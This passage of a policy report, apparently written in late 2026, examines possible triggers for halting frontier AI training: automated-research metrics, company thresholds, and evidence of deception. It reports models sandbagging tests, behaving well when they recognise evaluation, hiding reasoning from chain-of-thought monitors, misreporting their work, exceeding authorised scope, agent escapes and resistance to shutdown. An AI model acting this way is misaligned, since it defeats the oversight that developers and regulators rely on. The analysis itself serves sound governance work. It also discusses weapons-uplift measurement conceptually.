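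Forecasts give a rough idea of when AI research might be automated. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a better than 60 percent chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A September 2026 paper by 22 researchers on the possibility of an intelligence explosion mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Clark and OpenAI have a commercial interest in the subject, and the extrapolations assume that the trend continues.

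### What people asked for in 2026

In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text and an early count of signatories, who made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's. Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki signed. The signatories warned that automated research might accelerate AI "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

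The letter set no condition for using those tools, so people who disagreed about whether a slowdown would ever be necessary could all sign it. OpenAI came slightly closer to a trigger when it endorsed the letter. It wrote that the acceleration may at some point be so high that the world will need to slow AI's advance, but did not say how high. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger, and compared it to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and begin by praising the shorter commute.

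In September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. In an essay published a few days later, Amodei argued that companies should slow down immediately because AI was increasingly building its successors and because the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a fanatically devoted group.

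Amodei specified no capability that would trigger a halt. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed that companies take "adequate" time to align and protect their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they had. Democratic countries would then agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress and try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not define adequate time or say what rate of progress would be too fast.

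In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a powerful new model, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

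The length of the wait matters because Anthropic now trains models quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models. One finished training in July 2026, one in August or September, and one in September or October. Under a 90-day wait, Anthropic could not have used the July model for capabilities research until October, when it would have been about two generations old because the last of the three was finished or nearly so. Under a 14-day wait, Anthropic could have used it by mid-August at the latest.

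A waiting period applies to every new frontier model, so no one has to decide when AI has become too good at research. An inspector would need the date training ended and a record of what the model did afterwards. But companies could keep training throughout, with help from older models, so a waiting period would slow the feedback rather than stop it. Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that it could build AI safely. That promise covers only Anthropic, which would judge for itself when the condition was met.

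### Measures of automation

There are four main candidate measures for a trigger based on automated AI research, and Anthropic has disclosed figures for most of them.

| Measure | Recent figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, mid-2026 | Coding is only part of research |
| Share of research that AI leads | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | Depends on how someone rates each task |
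| Length of task that AI completes | At least 16 hours at 50% success, Claude Mythos Preview | Too few long test tasks |
| Pace of progress | About double the earlier rate at Anthropic, October 2026 | Does not identify the cause |

**Code.** The share of code written by AI is easy to count, but it is already near its maximum while people still direct the research. The amount of code is not a much better measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree. Code that a model writes in seconds may well be longer or less useful than code that a person took an hour to write.

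Claude "leads" a task when it can carry out complex work from start to finish on a simple instruction, with a person supervising. It led almost none of Anthropic's research work in February 2026 and about 26 percent by August. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης* adds that no task was fully autonomous. A version of Claude rated the work using a scoring system from another AI company, and people then checked the results.

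The share of AI research led by AI comes closest to measuring what people fear, because it tracks the decline of the human role. But a company could easily stay below a limit of, say, 50 percent by having an employee approve each step of tasks that Claude would otherwise have led. The Beijing red line on self-improvement has the same weakness.

METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.5 could manage tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. It would therefore have met a four-hour trigger at the 50 percent rate but not at the 80 percent rate. METR now considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it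 would need harder ones before states could set a trigger at a full working week. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) projected that agents might manage week-long software engineering tasks by early 2027.

An AI system that can complete long tasks cannot necessarily do good research. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a stricter test from that summer. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original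 researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that choosing what to investigate and judging whether a result means anything may be harder to automate than carrying out the work.

**Pace.** The feedback argument predicts that progress will speed up, but measuring the pace gives a late signal because a company needs months of results to show that a faster pace is sustained. After a year at double speed, it will have made two years of progress at the earlier rate.

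### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The company's test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

OpenAI set two levels in its 2025 framework. At the "high" level, a model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. At the "critical" level, AI research is fully automated. OpenAI would recognise this either from an agent better than human research scientists or from progress at five times the 2024 pace, with a new model generation about every four weeks, sustained for several months. OpenAI promises to halt development at the critical level, as it also does for cyber-offence.

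Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also has two levels. One is met when AI has been used to accelerate AI development and progress is substantially faster than in the past. The other is met when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

A state that adopted OpenAI's fivefold standard would act very late. If agreeing on a halt then took six months, six or seven new generations of models might appear in the meantime. Google DeepMind's standard of "substantially" could be met much sooner, but two governments with the same data could disagree about whether it had been. Anthropic's doubling is early enough to be useful and specific enough to test, at least in principle, so the dispute over whether Anthropic has already reached it is a good trial of capability triggers in general.

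### Has the pace doubled?

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, where the company's central estimate was just under a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

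METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's current pace of model improvement at roughly double its average between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'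 are.

The public record shows no doubling in the pace of progress. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so a doubled pace would be about 30 points a year. The score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

Unreleased models explain part of the difference. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9. A halt trigger based on public scores might therefore come months late.

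Even a clear doubling would not show that AI had caused it. Epoch AI found that its index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. This near-doubling began when AI wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code, so something else must have caused most of it. A trigger measured against the 2023 pace would have come close to starting a halt in 2024, for reasons that had little to do with automated research. A trigger could also miss AI's contribution. If AI doubled researchers' output just as new ideas became twice as hard to find, the index would keep rising at 15 points a year.

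METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. If that guess is right and the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, so Anthropic is close to a doubling caused by AI but has not reached it. If the pace has tripled, which is the upper end of METR's range, AI alone has made progress 2.6 times as fast, well above a doubling.

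People who have studied the same evidence have reached different conclusions. Ajeya Cotra of METR, describing her colleagues' investigation, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It says the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

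The direct way to establish the cause would be an experiment in which some researchers work with AI and others work without it. METR (2026) tried this with software developers, but a growing number declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people helped most were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make AI's effect look smaller than it is. A company is even less likely to stop using its models for a year to provide a comparison.

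Anthropic employees using its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The gap between 12 and 2 is a reason to reject any trigger that relies on a staff survey.

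### The data belong to the companies

Outsiders can test whether a released model writes dangerous code or helps with a weapon, but they need information from inside a company to tell how much of its research is done by AI. They need benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing use, and interviews with the staff who do the research.

METR had all of these because Anthropic invited it in, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that an explanation of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, full transparency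 would worsen the race that a halt is supposed to prevent. It is also reasonable to suspect a company of using this argument to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is doing so.

The problem extends beyond the redactions. METR concluded that Anthropic's public report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish these criticisms. No outsider has published a comparable investigation of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so Anthropic now appears closest to the trigger partly because it let evaluators in. Under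 a treaty, that would give every company a reason to keep evaluators out.

Evaluators who work permanently inside each company would reduce this difficulty. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October. Zvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have given less access than originally promised because they still want to protect their intellectual property. This concern would be much stronger between the United States and China, since each government would have to let foreign inspectors, or a body that both trusted, learn how its best companies improve their models.

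Anthropic has suggested a more modest step: every leading developer would regularly publish the same figures, calculated by a public method. It has already disclosed that it runs about 30,000 agents on research and engineering, and that it recently devoted about 6 percent of its research computing to safety. Publishing such figures reveals few secrets, and inspectors could check some of them against computing records. A government could use them to see how much research AI agents were doing, but not how much faster the models were improving as a result.

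## Evidence of misalignment, deception and power seeking

Tests for replication and automated research mostly measure what a system can do. Evidence of what a system tends to do could also trigger a halt, such as evidence that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, gathers power, or misleads the people who check it. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) defines "scheming" as hiding true abilities and objectives while covertly pursuing misaligned goals.

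### One bad case and many good ones

Testers can find out whether a model can break into a server by telling it to try, but they can't find out whether it would deceive them unprompted by asking it to, because the request changes what they are measuring. They have to watch the model work and hope that a situation comes up that shows whether it would.

A single clear case of unprompted deception is strong evidence of misalignment, but a clean test record does little to rule misalignment out. If a model does nothing suspicious in 3,000 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a model given a million tasks a day would misbehave about 1,000 times daily. The true rate could be higher still if the tests do not resemble real work or if the model can tell them apart from it.

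A tendency is also easier to change than an ability. A developer might correct a deceptive model with a few weeks of further training, so a halt triggered by a tendency could be short. But the training might only teach the model to deceive more carefully, and the test results could be the same in both cases.

### The wording of the Beijing lines

Under the IDAIS line on power seeking, no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". A model that could seize control of a company's servers but never tries has not crossed this line, because it has taken no action. The word "to" also implies a purpose. An agent that gives itself administrator rights because that is the quickest way to install a program gains power, but it may have been trying only to install the program.

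"Unduly" implies that some increases are acceptable, such as when an agent opens a cloud account at a user's request. The signatories did not explain how an inspector should recognise an undue increase, or how large it must be. The word "its" also excludes systems that gather power for their owners, though such a system could be just as dangerous if its owner is planning a coup.

The Future Society records that participants at the London workshop discussed a rule that does not require judging a model's motives. The rule would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and prohibit them from using large financial or cloud computing services. An inspector could check compliance from account records. However, the rule would exclude many useful agents, and participants worried that a capable model could get around it, for example by persuading a person to obtain the resources.

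The deception line prohibits any system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. Because the line concerns ability, a model could cross it without ever having deceived anyone, if it would succeed when told to. But a model that lies to a customer about whether it tested some code doesn't cross it, because the customer is neither a designer nor a regulator and the lie has nothing to do with the other lines.

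"Consistently" is difficult to apply because testers only catch the deceptions that fail, so a model that fools them every time looks safe. One solution is to use a model whose abilities the testers already know. They could tell it to do its best in some runs and to fail deliberately in others, then ask colleagues to pick out the faked failures. If the colleagues did no better than chance, the model would have shown that it could consistently mislead them.

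### Hidden abilities and recognised tests

Deliberate underperformance in a test is called sandbagging. If states agreed to halt training when a model succeeded at 50 percent of replication tasks, a model capable of 80 percent could score 30 percent, and training would continue. It could do the same in tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, so an undetected ability to sandbag would defeat every capability trigger, leaving only a compute threshold unaffected.

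The Future Society warns that once a system can deceive effectively, the window for safety interventions "could quickly vanish", which is a reason to treat deception as the most urgent of the five Beijing lines. The workshop participants also raised a "black box problem", in which current monitoring tools may not detect that a system has crossed any line if it behaves one way in tests while pursuing other goals.

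A model that recognises a test may also unintentionally make the results unreliable by behaving better than usual. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that awareness of being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run.

Suppose a model behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, and the tests it recognised were otherwise no different from the rest. If it recognised 20.6 percent of tests, testers would miss about a fifth of its misbehaviour, which is a tolerable error, but if it recognised 95 percent, they would miss nearly all of it. The real error could be larger at any level of recognition, because the scenarios most likely to elicit misbehaviour may also be the easiest to recognise as tests.

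OpenAI has since warned that future models could use the same awareness to fake good behaviour during training or to get around oversight when staff use them inside the company.

### GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

If test results are unreliable, developers can also monitor how a model reaches its answers. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes that it is about to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

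OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its own chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when they asked it to commit certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks this may largely limit the danger to tasks that need little reasoning.

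Astra has crossed the Beijing deception line if the wording covers any model that can hide its abilities from its designers when told to. It has not if the designers must actually misunderstand what the model can do, because OpenAI detected the ability by testing for it. The sabotage results would probably not count on either reading, because the sabotage happened only "sometimes" and the wording requires "consistently".

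The same document describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. These results are compatible, because a model can become better at hiding things and less inclined to do it. But they are not fully independent. If the monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, some of the drop in flags could come from Astra writing less down.

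Developers' design choices affect how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning. Astra uses looped Transformers, a network design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique so far that people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

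Unlike most propensity rules, a standard of this kind could apply before training. An inspector could read the planned design and refuse a run that would produce an unreadable model, without waiting for the model to deceive anyone.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman make monitorability the test for passing their first threshold because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Pachocki had called a week earlier for developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before each threshold.

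### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them first.

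The new model had these faults but was also less likely to stop before finishing a task, a problem OpenAI calls "model laziness". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The model sometimes reached for outside tools and services even when doing so could be unsafe. An inspector could interpret that as power seeking or as excessive persistence in finishing a task.

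OpenAI published too little for outsiders to tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra misled users in one task out of ten or one out of a thousand. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not name the two evaluations on which the model did worse.

The decision is still good evidence that alignment tests can lead a company to give up a release, but it did not limit training. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6. Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. A trigger based on the same findings would have had to stop that further training too, even though OpenAI would also use the training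 to try to fix the problem.

OpenAI did stop training that month for a different reason, the escape of 20 September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. GPT-6.1 Astra was not among them.

### The dispute over contrived tests

Much of the evidence for deception comes from artificial scenarios, which critics say invite the behaviour. A model that evades its monitors because testers told it to is following an instruction. If testers instead give it a goal it can reach only by breaking rules, a model trained on human fiction may break them just because that is the obvious way for the story to end.

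Defenders reply that testers have to look for rare behaviour deliberately. If a model deceives people once in 100,000 tasks, ordinary testing will probably never show it, but a company with millions of users would have such cases every day. Carmakers crash cars on purpose for the same reason. The comparison is imperfect because engineers know roughly how a staged crash relates to a real one, while nobody knows this about staged deception.

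OpenAI accepts part of the critics' point. It cautions that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. The value of such tests depends on the question:

| What testers do | What a bad result shows | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to evade its monitors | It is able to | It followed an instruction |
| Make a rule an obstacle to the model's goal | It may break rules under pressure | The scenario invited it |
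| Watch the model do ordinary work | It misbehaves unprompted | Rare behaviour may not appear |

The Beijing line on deception covers what a system can do, so tests with explicit instructions are the right evidence for it, and the critics' objection is weak. The objection is much stronger against claims of power seeking, because the power-seeking line covers what a system does. A trigger for power seeking would need cases from ordinary work, or at least from scenarios in which the model had an easy, permitted way to succeed.

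Better evidence may come from inside the companies. In November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside groups access to some of its internal resources. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months assessing four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covertly working against their developers' intentions.
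- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Only the second claim depends on artificial scenarios. For the others, the team can examine training data, records of interventions, and behaviour that monitors flagged. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

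### Safety cases before training

Because a lack of observed misbehavior is only weak evidence that a model is safe, a rule could require developers to justify each training run in advance instead of waiting for a model to misbehave. Other dangerous industries do this with safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

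On 28 September 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed extending the idea from deployment to training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power do not face.

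The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if the rate passed a set threshold. Automated graders would not see the model's chain of thought, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to write it whatever it was doing. Developers would also keep unalterable records of agents' actions.

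Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Training would pause automatically if staff failed to acknowledge a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI had already adopted a similar rule in August. Staff are expected to pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security violation is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

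By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. If states required the same of every developer, the rule would work like the Beijing burden of proof, and a weak safety case would be enough to stop a training run. A developer could argue that containment and monitoring would keep even a misaligned model from doing much harm, without having to prove that the model was well behaved. That argument has been harder to make since the attack on Hugging Face in July.

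The proposal is far from an international trigger. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply to internal or external deployment. The people with a veto work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. It is also unclear how much evidence is enough. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned run to gather "more evidence of alignment", among other things. OpenAI says it restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a network restriction exists than that a model is aligned.

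### Stopping the other developers

A fault in one model is a poor reason to stop every developer. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor from the same company, so its faults are weak evidence of how a competitor's model behaves. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to make a slowdown unnecessary. Anthropic may have been right about its own models.

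A treaty that stopped everyone after one confirmed case would also be open to abuse. A company that had fallen behind could deliberately train a model to deceive and use it to stop the leaders.

AI companies train their models in similar ways, so a fault found in one may be present in others. If rewards for finishing tasks lead agents to exceed what users have authorised, any developer that uses such rewards could have the same problem and might not have looked for it. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It has asked for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

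A finding strong enough to stop training everywhere would probably have to show that a model, without being prompted to, had concealed a dangerous ability from its developer or tried to take control of systems. Outside testers would need to reproduce the behaviour, and it would have to persist after the developer tried to correct it. No published finding meets this standard. The case for stopping competitors would also depend on finding the same behaviour in their models. States could require every developer to run the same test within, say, 30 days, and extend the halt to those that found the behaviour or refused to test for it.

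Losing the ability to monitor models is a better reason to stop several developers than an episode of bad behaviour. OpenAI reports that monitoring becomes less reliable as models become more capable. If so, a competitor with an equally capable model may face the same problem, even if its model behaves well. If all developers rely on reading chains of thought, a model that can reliably defeat this method is a reason to doubt everyone's monitoring. So far, though, the evidence for the trend comes mainly from OpenAI's own models, and a competitor with a different design might have avoided the problem.

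China's government would also have to recognise the danger. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that in September 2026 TC260, the country's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, identified disobedience and deception as risks of AI models and discussed industry reports of sandbagging and resistance to shutdown. Negotiators could therefore start from a shared list of worrying behaviours, but they would still have to agree on how much evidence should be required to stop a training run. Participants at the London workshop expected governments and companies to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough.

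## Biological and chemical weapons uplift

Governments may find it easier to agree on triggers for biological and chemical weapons uplift than on how much deception should stop a training run. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention already ban these weapons outright, so states would not have to settle whether the harm is unacceptable before negotiating. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that a new biological agent as severe as the most dangerous known ones could kill millions of people, with few defences available.

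Rival states also share a fear of terrorists. China's State Council Information Office (2025) wrote that scientific progress had made the risk of non-state groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction "more multifaceted". The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, warn in their *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity* that malicious actors could exploit advances in bioscience and AI. Neither organisation is a government, but the statement suggests that specialists in China and the United States describe the danger in similar terms.

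The precedent usually cited is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that biosecurity specialists fear AI could make such attacks easier for similar groups. It also describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants using several chatbots, including for help with explosives. This finding is evidence that terrorists will try to use AI, though explosives are much easier to make than biological weapons.

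### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task over what other tools already allow. The simplest measure is a ratio:

uplift = success rate with the AI system ÷ success rate with other tools

Suppose 100 beginners try to repair a mechanical watch using only a search engine, and 10 succeed. Another 100 also have an AI assistant, and 15 succeed. The uplift is 1.5 as a ratio, or five percentage points as a difference. On a harder watch, the assistant might raise the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The ratio is now 3, but if 1,000 people try, the assistant adds only two successes, compared with 50 on the easier watch. If a trigger used the ratio alone, the second case would count as worse.

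The result also depends on what the new model is compared with. If 8 of 100 beginners would succeed with the tools of 2021, 14 with last year's AI model, and 15 with the new model, the new model's uplift is about 1.9 over the 2021 tools and 1.07 over last year's model. A developer that compared each model only with its predecessor could report a negligible uplift every year while the total uplift kept growing.

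*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes knowledge-based uplift, such as help with writing a plan, from "real uplift", which is help with carrying it out. A written test can measure knowledge-based uplift in an afternoon, but measuring real uplift requires a laboratory.

### Whose ability, and compared with what

The Beijing statement covers any AI system that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". "Actors" could mean a lone student or a government laboratory, and the IDAIS signatories set no baseline for "substantially". "Design" also leaves out help with making a weapon that has already been designed. The rest of the sentence may fill this gap by forbidding AI systems to violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions. However, those conventions bind states, so negotiators would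 have to specify what it means for an AI system to violate them.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two thresholds, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one mainly for new ones.

| Threshold | Whose ability counts | Weapons | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Any "actors" | Weapons of mass destruction | Not stated |
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
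| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or the model itself | Highly dangerous new threats; for the model itself, also regulated biological ones | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Known chemical or biological weapons | Not stated in the short wording |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Since May 2026, the model in place of leading specialists | New chemical or biological weapons | World-leading specialists |

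Only OpenAI's High level has a baseline fixed to a specific date. The threshold therefore doesn't shift as AI tools improve, but a new model could cross it without adding anything to what free models already offer.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could use laboratory equipment to complete the whole process for a new or regulated biological threat without human help. OpenAI's promise to halt development applies at this level, as it does for cyber-offence and automated research. At the High level, the company requires security controls during development and protections against misuse before release, but no halt. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI was still using both levels at the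 end of October.

CB-1 descends from an earlier Anthropic threshold for models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. According to the summary *CB Threat Models*, CB-2 used to cover models that could significantly help actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic revised CB-2 on 26 May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the new requirement that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

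Anthropic called the change a clarification, but a model could help a team of experts a great deal without being able to replace the best person in the field. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, but concluded that it had not reached CB-2. The model might have reached the threshold under the old wording, depending on how destructive the weapons were.

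### A test that could justify a halt

High scores on biology tests don't show that a model can help somebody make a weapon. Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, imagined the head of an AI company commissioning one test after another. The model first does well on an olympiad paper, but sceptics reply that anyone could look up the answers. It then matches doctoral students on questions that a search engine can't answer. Those questions still test only knowledge, so experts ask the model to work out why an experiment failed. Even if it can, a beginner might not know what to ask or might lack the manual skill to follow the advice.

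A model that fails one of these tests is probably safe, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Righetti feared that models would soon pass every available test and that decision-makers would still find the evidence too weak to justify a pause or other burdensome measures. Models soon passed many of the tests. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

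Righetti proposed starting from the evidence that would persuade people. Researchers would ask a large group of non-experts to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, randomly giving half of them an AI mentor and the other half only the internet. Each participant would have $50,000, perhaps three months, and a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab. They would have to find the method, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' checks and learn the practical skills themselves, and would receive a large reward if they succeeded. Righetti thought that if the AI group did much better, experts and officials might agree that the model posed a massive risk.

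He didn't say how much better it would have to do, but asked whether a 5 percent success rate would be frightening enough to justify drastic action, or whether it would take 50 percent. A reader commenting on *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* noted that both groups might succeed often. Righetti's criteria would then give no reason to restrict AI, because the internet would already be enough, even though the danger would be greater than anyone had thought.

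### The laboratory trial of 2025

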